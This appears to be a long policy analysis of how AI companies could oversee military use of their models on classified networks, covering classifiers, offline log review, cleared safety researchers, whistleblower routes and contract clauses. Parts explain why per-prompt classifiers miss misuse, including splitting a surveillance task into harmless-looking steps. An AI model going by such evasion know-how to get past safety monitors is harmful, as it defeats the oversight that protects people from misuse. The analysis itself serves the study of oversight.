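OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards. In such a setup, one classifier might check the request before the model answers, and another might check the answer. Either could stop the exchange, or let it continue and raise an alert. If a cleared OpenAI employee reads the alert, the company has both visibility and control. If only the department can read it, OpenAI has a filter that works as it designed but doesn't know what the filter caught. Public evidence doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

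On Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard would record a risk score and do nothing else. The model would answer unless its training led it to refuse. Even if the score were very high, Anthropic would not find out, and the analyst could send the same request the next day. The government could use the scores to audit its own analysts, which might be worthwhile, but that would be the government's safeguard rather than Anthropic's.

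The third arrangement is a filter that the company adjusts when the customer asks, as Google has promised to do. Suppose the filter blocks the request and the analyst's unit complains. The department asks Google to relax the setting, Google's engineers do so, and the request goes through the following week. Google has given up control over the result, but it has learned that the customer found a particular filter inconvenient, which may be more than Anthropic would learn from Claude Gov. Even without a right to refuse requests to change the filter, a safety team could at least keep a list of them and ask why the customer was making them.

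### Why a classifier cannot judge purpose

The company could not reliably tell under any of these arrangements whether the analyst was doing something forbidden, because a permitted request and a forbidden one could have the same wording. The request is ordinary foreign intelligence work if the building is a militia's safe house abroad. But if it is a mosque in Ohio and the phones belong to the people who pray there, the request looks like the domestic surveillance that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they rule out.

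A classifier could flag a request because its coordinates are in Ohio, but the target might be a foreign spy whom the agency may have lawful authority to follow there. Foreign coordinates don't guarantee that a request is harmless either, because Americans travel abroad. The analyst might also divide the work into steps, perhaps only for convenience, first asking the model to group some points on a grid and then asking which groups recur at night. Neither step looks much like surveillance by itself.

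OpenAI's contract makes the problem harder because its surveillance restriction depends on intent. The language OpenAI added on 2 March bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, and the parties understood this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking. A classifier can only process what users type, which may not reveal the intent of the people giving the orders. The system could ask users to state their purpose and legal authority with each request. This would help catch honest mistakes, but a user who meant to break the rules could enter false information.

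Classifiers work better where the text itself is dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are hazardous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can often flag them correctly without information about the user. Even then, the user's identity sometimes matters, as it did when commercial Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

A question that may be acceptable about one phone would be mass surveillance if asked about 40,000 Americans. A safeguard that scores each prompt separately could miss this. To detect it, a reviewer would have to search logs for patterns across many users and many days. Offline monitoring is the best suited to this of the safeguards Anthropic listed for its commercial models, but it has no access to the records it would need for the department's use of Claude.

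A classifier can also produce mostly false alarms when few prompts break the terms. In a hypothetical example, operators send 100,000 prompts a day, 10 of which are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine or ten would be real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, or a full working day for ten or eleven cleared reviewers. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt would reduce the work but miss more of the forbidden prompts. Automatically blocking every flagged prompt would stop about a hundred permitted requests for each forbidden one.

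The department has made a similar complaint. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic's two restrictions had a considerable grey area around them, and that the military could not work with a model that might unexpectedly block certain applications. The concern is reasonable for an analyst with an urgent job, but it is also a reason to expect the customer to press for looser filters where the text is most ambiguous.

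### How companies find out about uses in practice

Without logs, a company has to rely on what customers, contractors and journalists tell it. The most contested example followed the American raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the military used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. An Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether this had happened. The official said the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot" in the raid.

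Anthropic denied this. A spokesperson said that the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out a conversation that one side meant as technical and the other heard as criticism. The comment to a software vendor that Michael described to the California court was probably part of the same episode, though the court's account does not name the raid or Palantir.

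On either account, Anthropic had no record of its own to check. The practical way for an executive to find out whether Claude had been used in the raid was to ask the contractor, which might not have been free to answer.

Asking questions also proved risky. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the questioning had "further compounded" Anthropic's hostile posture. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that reasoning, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". A safety researcher at another company might still hesitate to call a contractor after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

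A company may know little even about an operation that has become a public scandal. The Intercept reported that Amodei could not say whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed the Iranian schoolchildren, which fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses its models. His answer is not evidence that Claude was involved. Central Command reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran, so the question is fair, but a report about the whole bombing campaign does not show whether Claude was used in this strike. The reported use of Claude in the campaign would not have defied the department's ban, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

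If Claude did contribute to the strike in Iran, Anthropic's researchers would want to know what data the operators gave it, what it answered and whether anyone checked the answer. A model that mistook a school for a military building might make the same kind of mistake in other work, including civilian work. If the model warned of a school and the operators missed the warning, that problem might also recur elsewhere, but the fix would be to change how the software presents its answers. Anthropic can investigate such failures on its commercial service, but for the strike it would depend on the department to share the records.

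## What cleared employees can do and what they may tell colleagues

A company could see more by getting clearances for some of its safety researchers and placing them where the model runs. OpenAI has promised something similar. It said that under its February 2026 agreement, cleared engineers would work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI presented these staff as extra assurance that the department would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

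### What "in the loop" would have to mean

In discussions of weapons, a human "in the loop" is usually a person who must approve an action before a machine takes it. OpenAI seems to use the phrase more loosely. The one task it gives the researchers is to "help improve systems over time", which sounds like engineering. OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers there will be, what they can read or whether they can stop anything.

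An amendment of 27 February in the released contract papers allows OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help government staff set up and use the system, The Intercept reported. They can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. An engineer there might see a good deal of how the military actually uses the system. But the engineer's job is to help the customer, and someone who has spent months helping a unit get better answers may be slow to report that unit, or may come to see the work as the unit does.

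The amendment's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might set out the researchers' role. The government also blacked out the text of a part on the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but it is readable in the version that OpenAI and the department call a draft, which The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described. That text defines mission models as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

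A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement and promised the correct version without giving a date. Whatever the contract's final wording, a company might well clear its safety researchers to test and refine models. They could be looking for dangerous behaviour or for refusals to remove, so their job title doesn't establish that they are checking on the customer.

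The researchers would have real authority only if they could search the logs themselves. If they saw only what operators chose to show them, they would learn about software faults but probably not about misuse.

They would also need some power to pause the system. An armed force is unlikely to let a contractor halt an operation, but it could conceivably let one suspend a type of request until the company and the department have discussed it. Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026). That assurance wouldn't help a researcher who objected to a task the model didn't refuse.

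Finally, the researchers would have to report to the safety team, because the manager responsible for government sales might not pass on their concerns. Someone on the safety team would also need a clearance to receive the report, and security rules make that hard to arrange.

### Who can get access

Contractors that handle classified information must follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Companies must keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not use them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". OpenAI therefore could not request clearances for 20 researchers on the chance that one of them might someday have to investigate a complaint.

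Any authorised holder of the information can decide who needs to know it, so one cleared researcher could brief another without asking the department, as long as the colleague needed the information for work under the contract. A briefing about possible misuse would be hard to justify if that work covered only installation and testing. But the responsible government authority decides who gets access to intelligence about sources and methods, and to special access programmes, which have tighter controls than ordinary secrets.

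The department is both the customer and the agency that oversees its contractors' clearances. If it suspends an employee's eligibility, the company must immediately cut off that person's access. I know of no case in which the department has used this power against an AI company's safety staff, but a researcher who expects to criticise the department would have reason to consider the possibility.

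Many other candidates are ruled out because they are not US citizens. Companies must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. In rare cases, the government can give a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" if the person has unusual expertise urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it.

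Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so this affects a large part of its staff. A British researcher who knew more than anyone about a particular flaw in Gemini might qualify for limited access, but only up to the Secret level and only to information that the US government had cleared for release to Britain. Limited access never covers intelligence information. The researcher might therefore be able to help with a logistics system but not check whether an intelligence unit was using the model for surveillance. The rule depends on citizenship, so it applies equally to a British researcher working in San Francisco.

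### Officers and directors

A company with a facility clearance must have at least three cleared roles, none of which requires knowledge of AI safety. One employee may fill more than one role. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* lists a senior management official with ultimate authority over the facility, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider threat programme. The senior management official must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and can't delegate responsibility for them.

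The rules also cover anyone else with direct or indirect authority over the company's management or its classified work, which would normally include directors. The government can require these people to hold clearances, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board must affirm that the director will not have access and does not hold a position that "would enable them to adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" on classified contracts.

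That wording is awkward for a company that wants independent safety oversight. As a security rule, it probably wouldn't stop an excluded director from voting on whether to renew a contract. But if a company gave its head of safety a personal veto over classified work, the head of safety would seem to have exactly the kind of authority the rule covers. The government could require the head of safety to get a clearance. The company could instead ask to exclude the head of safety, but its board would then have to affirm nearly the opposite of what it had just done. Such a veto fits the rules much better if the person who holds it is cleared.

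The most senior cleared person may rank below the company's top executives. A subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, was the party to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance too, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If it decides that the parent doesn't need one, the parent's executives could be in the same position as an uncleared safety team. OpenAI has not said which arrangement it has.

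### A researcher who sees a breach

Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher can read the logs. A unit that guards a military base in the United States has bought phone-location and app data from a broker. The unit asks the model to profile the 6,000 people who live or work nearby and rank them by apparent security risk.

This looks like a breach of OpenAI's red line on domestic surveillance and of the contract language on commercially acquired data that OpenAI added in March. The project may still be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy such data, and that using AI to analyse huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance that no law prohibits. Suppose also that the department's lawyers have approved the project.

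The researcher can first raise the issue with the unit, or with the official who manages the contract if that official is cleared for the project. Both already have access to the information, so telling them doesn't breach secrecy, and it may be enough if the unit has misunderstood the terms. If the unit thinks it is complying, the researcher will need support from the company.

The researcher can share the details with a cleared colleague whose work on the contract includes such questions, or with the senior management official, who is supposed to be fully informed about classified operations. The official is probably the better choice, being both cleared and senior. But an official who runs the subsidiary that sells to the government would also have the most to lose from the complaint. The facility security officer can advise on who may hear what, but their job is to protect secrets, not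 to enforce the usage policy.

The researcher cannot give the details to a head of safety who has no clearance. Before getting access, the researcher signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government, so OpenAI cannot waive it. Leaving out the name of the base or putting the facts in general terms would not help, because under federal regulations (eCFR), classified information stays classified when someone paraphrases or restates it.

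The researcher could probably say something like "I have a concern about the contract and I've taken it to the senior management official." A more specific statement, such as "we have a problem with the surveillance red line," might reveal too much, and it would be sensible to ask the security officer first. A head of safety who heard the first statement could press for another cleared person to investigate, or urge the chief executive to ask the department for a briefing, but could not tell whether the researcher was right.

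The board would be in much the same position. A cleared executive could recommend ending the contract but could not tell uncleared directors why. If two directors were cleared, they could examine the evidence and tell the others how they intended to vote. Boards often rely on a committee's judgement, but they can usually ask the committee to explain it.

The department could remove this obstacle whenever it wanted. The industrial security rules don't limit an agency's authority to give classified access to people it chooses, so the department could brief the head of safety or the whole board. But it might be reluctant to, because the briefing would help a supplier decide whether the department had broken the contract.

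If the cleared executives agreed with the researcher, they could ask the department to stop the profiling and to check whether other units were doing the same. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms. If the executives disagreed, the researcher could resign or refuse to keep working on the project, but could not tell colleagues or the public what the dispute was about.

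### Reporting outside the company

The researcher can also lawfully report the matter to the government. *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, part of the defence procurement rules, bars a contractor from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing on a defence contract. It protects reports to a member of Congress, GAO, the Justice Department, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or the company official who investigates misconduct. The rules also bar the department from awarding contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements would stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators. OpenAI therefore could not use its nondisclosure agreements to prevent such a report.

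None of this gives anyone a new right to disclose classified information. Members of Congress are on the list of recipients, but that doesn't make it legal to email them a classified prompt. The researcher would need an authorised recipient and a secure way to send the information. An inspector general's office is probably the most practical choice.

An employee who suffers reprisal has three years to complain to the department's inspector general. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and can take up to 180 more with the employee's agreement. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. This protection is substantial, but a company may still take action against an employee if an executive branch official with the necessary authority gives it an order that leaves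 it no discretion. The department might be able to use such an order to have a researcher taken off a project.

These protections don't apply to work for the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules. The U.S. Code protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing in that work to an appropriate inspector general, the head of the contracting agency, the Director of National Intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees. An older law, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, lets them send complaints securely to Congress through an agency's inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) notes that the older law has no specific protection against reprisal. An employee may therefore have to follow the older law's procedure and rely on the newer one for protection.

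Which rules apply depends on the customer. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, so OpenAI's researchers would mostly come under the procurement rules. Anthropic's staff might come under the intelligence rules, because intelligence agencies have used Claude. The procurement rules may not cover OpenAI's 2025 deal, however, because they refer throughout to a "contract" and don't mention other transaction agreements, the form that deal took. An employee should ask a lawyer before relying on the procurement rules.

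These whistleblower laws do not cover a breach of a company's usage policy by itself. For intelligence work, the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) lists the covered wrongdoing as violations of law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; waste of resources; abuse of authority; and substantial danger to public health and safety. The procurement rules have a similar list.

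The researcher in the example would have to fit the base unit's project into one of these categories, and "abuse of authority" is the most promising. The procurement rules define it as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with the successful performance of a contract. A unit that knowingly ignored a written limit in the contract might meet that definition. The researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of wrongdoing, so the report could be protected even if an investigation later found that the unit had done nothing wrong. The argument would be much weaker if the limit appeared only in a policy on OpenAI's website, because the department would not have agreed to it.

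Protecting an employee from being fired also doesn't necessarily stop the practice they reported. The procurement rules set out in detail how the inspector general must investigate a reprisal, but not what must happen about the original complaint. An inspector general who found the profiling lawful might well close the case, and the rules don't require anyone to tell OpenAI's safety team that it existed.

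The government also runs hotlines that contractors' employees can call without fear of reprisal. These are mainly for reporting security lapses, according to eCFR, so a colleague could use one to report the researcher for telling the board too much.

### The nuclear classifier

Uncleared staff can sometimes do useful work on a secret subject if the government decides what they need and releases it. Anthropic worked this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing whether Claude would give people dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

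After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It deliberately wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company's team. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards staff used the list to build a classifier. Because the agency couldn't release its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't release its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts based on examples from the agency. The agency checked the results, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

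In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were about nuclear weapons. If the test used 400 prompts, only about 107 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. False alarms matter far more in real traffic than in the test, because nuclear weapons prompts are rare there.

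When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, it wrongly flagged some that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The project worked without clearances for the whole safety team because only the knowledge of what to look for was secret. Anthropic's staff could run the classifier and check its mistakes because the conversations were on the company's commercial service. On a classified network, the conversations are secret too. The agency and Anthropic also wanted to catch the same people, whereas a classifier for OpenAI's red lines would monitor the department that had to help build it.

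The Department of Defense could still use part of the method. It could write unclassified descriptions of the requests its contracts forbid, along with invented examples, and uncleared researchers could build and test a classifier from them. Cleared staff would then have to run the classifier on the real prompts and review what it flagged. The nuclear agency spent a year testing before it wrote its list, and it had a strong interest in the result. The department would have to put similar effort into a tool that might catch its own units breaking the rules.

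## What the usage terms say

Anyone telling a classifier or a cleared reviewer which requests are forbidden would have to start with the wording of the contracts, much of which is secret. The public record consists mainly of the clauses OpenAI chose to publish, a court's description of Anthropic's policy, and press accounts of Google's terms.

### Four kinds of clause

A simple way to classify a usage term is to ask what would change if it were deleted. Suppose the law lets the department analyse location records it has bought, but a contract forbids this. Deleting the clause would let the department analyse those records, so the clause prohibits something the law allows. A company needs clauses like this if it wants to hold a customer to its own red lines.

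A promise to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restates a legal duty the department already has. The promise may still be worth having, because an unlawful search would then also breach the contract, but it doesn't help a safety team that objects to a legal use of the model.

Some terms are statements of intention, which only record what the parties expect or believe, often with a word such as "should". A conscientious commander may follow them, but they don't oblige anyone to. In a disclaimer of control, the company gives up a power it might otherwise have had, such as the right to object to a mission or keep a filter in place.

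A few words of qualification can turn a prohibition into a restatement, so the small phrases need close reading.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

On 9 January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth set a general rule in the department's AI strategy that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

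The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had already made this demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, before the memo, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The demand was that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Axios reported that by February the Pentagon was pressing all four leading companies to accept such terms, even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

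A contract that allows any lawful use places no new limit on the department, which must already obey the law. The company gives up the right to forbid a lawful use unless it writes that limit into the contract as an exception. The department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, because they can see the operation and the company can't.

The department had not released its standard clause when LexBlog described the memo, and it does not appear to have done so since. The classified agreement OpenAI signed seven weeks after the memo contains both a general permission and some limits, so the department was evidently willing to accept at least some added wording.

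In June, President Trump issued a broader instruction to the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This goes further than a rule about permitted uses, because a company could accept every lawful use and still run a classifier that blocks some requests, which would arguably "prevent use". The wording leaves it unclear whether the exception for government approval covers such a block or only modifications.

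The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), described these companies as ones that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this restates the law, so surveillance that is both authorised and lawful may continue.

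### Anthropic's two bans

Anthropic's policy for military work already allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic meant the surveillance ban to go beyond the law. Amodei told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports his public argument that AI can combine individually harmless location records, browsing history and social associations into a picture of any American's life. If an agency can lawfully obtain all those records, a promise to obey the law would not stop it from combining them.

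His case for the weapons ban rested mainly on reliability. Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. A better model might therefore remove much of the reason for that ban, but would make the surveillance ban more important.

The court's description of the policy does not define either use. For example, it does not specify how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass", or whether the weapons ban covers a model that picks targets for an officer to approve.

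Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argued that Anthropic's demands essentially matched existing US law, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*. She noted that Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That makes the weapons ban look less demanding than the dispute suggests. But the department can rewrite its own directive, while it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract. A weapon could also satisfy the directive even if Anthropic did not want Claude to run it.

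In a memo described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase exactly matched the scenario that worried Anthropic most. This is one side's account of a failed negotiation, but if it is accurate, the department found that specific phrase harder to accept than the general ban on surveillance.

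### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

The agreement that OpenAI published in part on 28 February opens by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements, and the clause doesn't identify the protocols. If the department sets those too, the clause holds it only to the law and its own rules.

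The weapons clause bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause adds no new restriction, because the department already had to follow those rules. OpenAI's public red line against directing autonomous weapons, however, has no such condition.

Even as a restatement, the clause may cover very little. Directive 3000.09 refers to human judgment, and a lawyer could argue that judgment is not the same as "human control". An officer who launches a drone, knowing that it will choose among targets in a certain area, has exercised judgment but may not control each strike. The Decoder reported that Shoker also criticised the word "direct". In her reading, OpenAI could accept its model being part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model did not make the final decision. For instance, the model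 might rank ten vehicles by how likely they are to be hostile, and a separate program might select one. The clause does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, so OpenAI has to rely on its cloud-only design to do so.

OpenAI's third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions, became narrower in the same way. The contract covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. If no rule requires a person to approve a system that scores people by trustworthiness, this clause doesn't forbid it.

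The original surveillance terms largely restated existing law and policy. They promised compliance with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, an executive order and the department's directives. They also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", but almost any internal rule could count as a constraint, and the department could argue that commercially available records are not private. The terms also ruled out using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it.

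On 2 March, OpenAI announced two additional sentences. The first, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

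The opening words could mean that the system will not be used for surveillance the law already forbids, which would add nothing, or that the parties consider the ban compatible with the law and apply it in addition. The second sentence favours the broader reading. The government can often buy personal data legally, so mentioning purchased data would have little effect if the ban went no further than the law. The department could cite the general permission for "all lawful purposes", but lawyers usually read a specific limit as an exception to a general permission. This is the only published OpenAI term that probably restricts the department more than the law does.

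The word "intentionally" narrows the clause, because a unit that collects data on thousands of Americans while looking for someone else could say it did not intend to watch them. "Domestic" may leave out Americans abroad. "U.S. persons" is a surveillance-law term for citizens, permanent residents, and some companies and groups, so the clause might not protect a foreign student living in Ohio.

The two sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract do not include the department's promise to keep its intelligence agencies off the service. The promise may be elsewhere in the contract, in which case it would limit who can use the system. If the department made it only in discussions, it is closer to a statement of intention. The department's plan to convene a working group with AI companies and cloud providers is also closer to a statement of intention. OpenAI expects the group to discuss privacy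 and new AI capabilities.

### Would a change in the law loosen OpenAI's terms?

OpenAI says the department must keep to the current surveillance and weapons standards even if the rules later change, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". That would be a valuable protection, since terms that only restate the law today would still bind the department if the law became looser.

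The published wording supports this claim in only one place, the sentence on verification, validation and testing, which cites Directive 3000.09 with a date, 25 January 2023. The ban on directing weapons has no date and uses the present tense, applying where policy "requires" human control. The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives, which would ordinarily mean whichever ones apply at the time. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" add little support, because lawyers use those names for the statutes including later amendments.

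In June the White House ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. If a new version no longer required human control over a certain type of drone, OpenAI could still insist on the 2023 testing standard under the published text, but the ban on directing that drone would probably lapse. Hegseth's January memo had also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. If that power extends to rules on human control, the department could waive them without rewriting the directive.

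OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the dated reference shows both sides meant the 2023 rules throughout. The department's lawyers could reply that the parties knew how to specify a date and did so only once. An unpublished clause might settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Without one, the claim is sound for weapons testing but doubtful for most of the rest. The March surveillance language is more durable if the broader reading is right, because a ban that goes beyond the law would still apply if the law were loosened.

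### Google, xAI and the companies added in May

Google's contract is classified, so its wording is known only from leaks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides reportedly agreed that the Pentagon should not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract reportedly gives Google no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions.

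If the contract itself uses "should not", the limit is a statement of intention, because drafters normally write "shall not" or "will not" to impose a duty, as OpenAI's contract does. The phrase about human oversight weakens the limit further. It may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, and if so, mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as a suitable person supervised it.

The sentence on vetoes disclaims control and matches Hegseth's statement to Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Google's promise to adjust its safety settings at the government's request goes further, since Google must help remove an obstacle as well as refrain from creating one. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against these uses without appropriate human oversight. That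 statement describes what Google believes and places no new duty on the department.

Less is known about xAI. On 1 May the department announced classified-network agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, quoted the announcement as saying the department would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use". The contracts may not use this phrase. The announcement set out no company-specific restrictions, but some may exist.

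Some of the seven companies supply chips or computing power, so they may not be the ones who write a model's usage policy. Reflection makes open-source models. If the department can run its own copy of one, any limit on its use would have to come from the licence or a separate agreement, and Reflection might have no role in the model's daily operation.

### The government-wide clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, drafted its own AI clause in early 2026. The clause matters to AI companies such as Anthropic, which agreed with GSA in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

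The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A company could apparently have kept refusals it had trained into the model, but not a separate filter enforcing its usage policy.

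The draft also restricted what staff could see. Under its "eyes off" rules, people could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and the government could see a log of each access. A safety researcher who wanted to sample prompts to check for misuse would have struggled to meet that test.

After industry objected, GSA dropped the broad licence in June and limited use to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October and, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), overrides any conflicting terms of service. A supplier's ban on domestic surveillance might still apply where nothing in the contract calls for such work, because there would be no conflict,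 but the clause could override the ban if an agency ordered a system for that purpose.

GSA's clause also requires a supplier to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, and it lets the government suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause applies to GSA's contracts and does not change the Pentagon's direct agreements with AI companies.

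### Purchased location data under each set of terms

The differences are easiest to see when the purpose is respectable and the data are mostly about Americans. Suppose a military counterintelligence unit in a port city where the navy builds submarines buys six months of location records for 400,000 phones. It asks a model to find phones that move as a foreign spy's might, with repeated visits to viewpoints over the shipyard and long detours on the way home. The model returns 60 phones. Assume that the purchase and the search are both legal.

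| Terms | Words that matter | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" | Forbidden, but open to argument |
| Anthropic's draft with the disputed phrase | "analysis of bulk acquired data" | Forbidden, if the phrase was a ban on such analysis of Americans' data |
| OpenAI, 28 February | "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" | Allowed |
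| OpenAI, after 2 March | "deliberate tracking", including with purchased data | Disputed |
| Google, as reported | "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Allowed if an analyst supervises, and Google has no veto in any case |
| xAI and others added in May | "lawful operational use" | Allowed, as far as the terms are known |
| GSA's first draft | "any lawful Government purpose" | Allowed, and a supplier's policy could not justify a refusal |

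According to The Decoder, anonymous sources told reporters that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI on bulk data about Americans, including their locations, browsing histories and card transactions.

The unit could argue that it was looking for foreign agents and that Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic could answer that tracing the movements of 400,000 people is mass surveillance whatever the purpose. It had also warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and this search would do so almost by design. The disputed phrase would have made the argument much shorter because it described only the method, not the unit's motives.

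The case would be closer under OpenAI's March language. The unit would say that it deliberately tracked suspected foreigners and only incidentally processed everyone else. OpenAI could reply that the unit knew it was tracing hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that the parties had mentioned purchased data precisely to cover projects like this. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, but the department could make a serious one based on the word "intentionally".

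The answer could also change partway through the work. Suppose one of the 60 phones belongs to a US citizen, and an analyst who knows this asks where the owner sleeps and whom they meet. That looks much more like deliberate tracking of a US person than the first search did. A cleared safety researcher might have a good case for stopping this request but not the first search, even though the request affects one person rather than 400,000.

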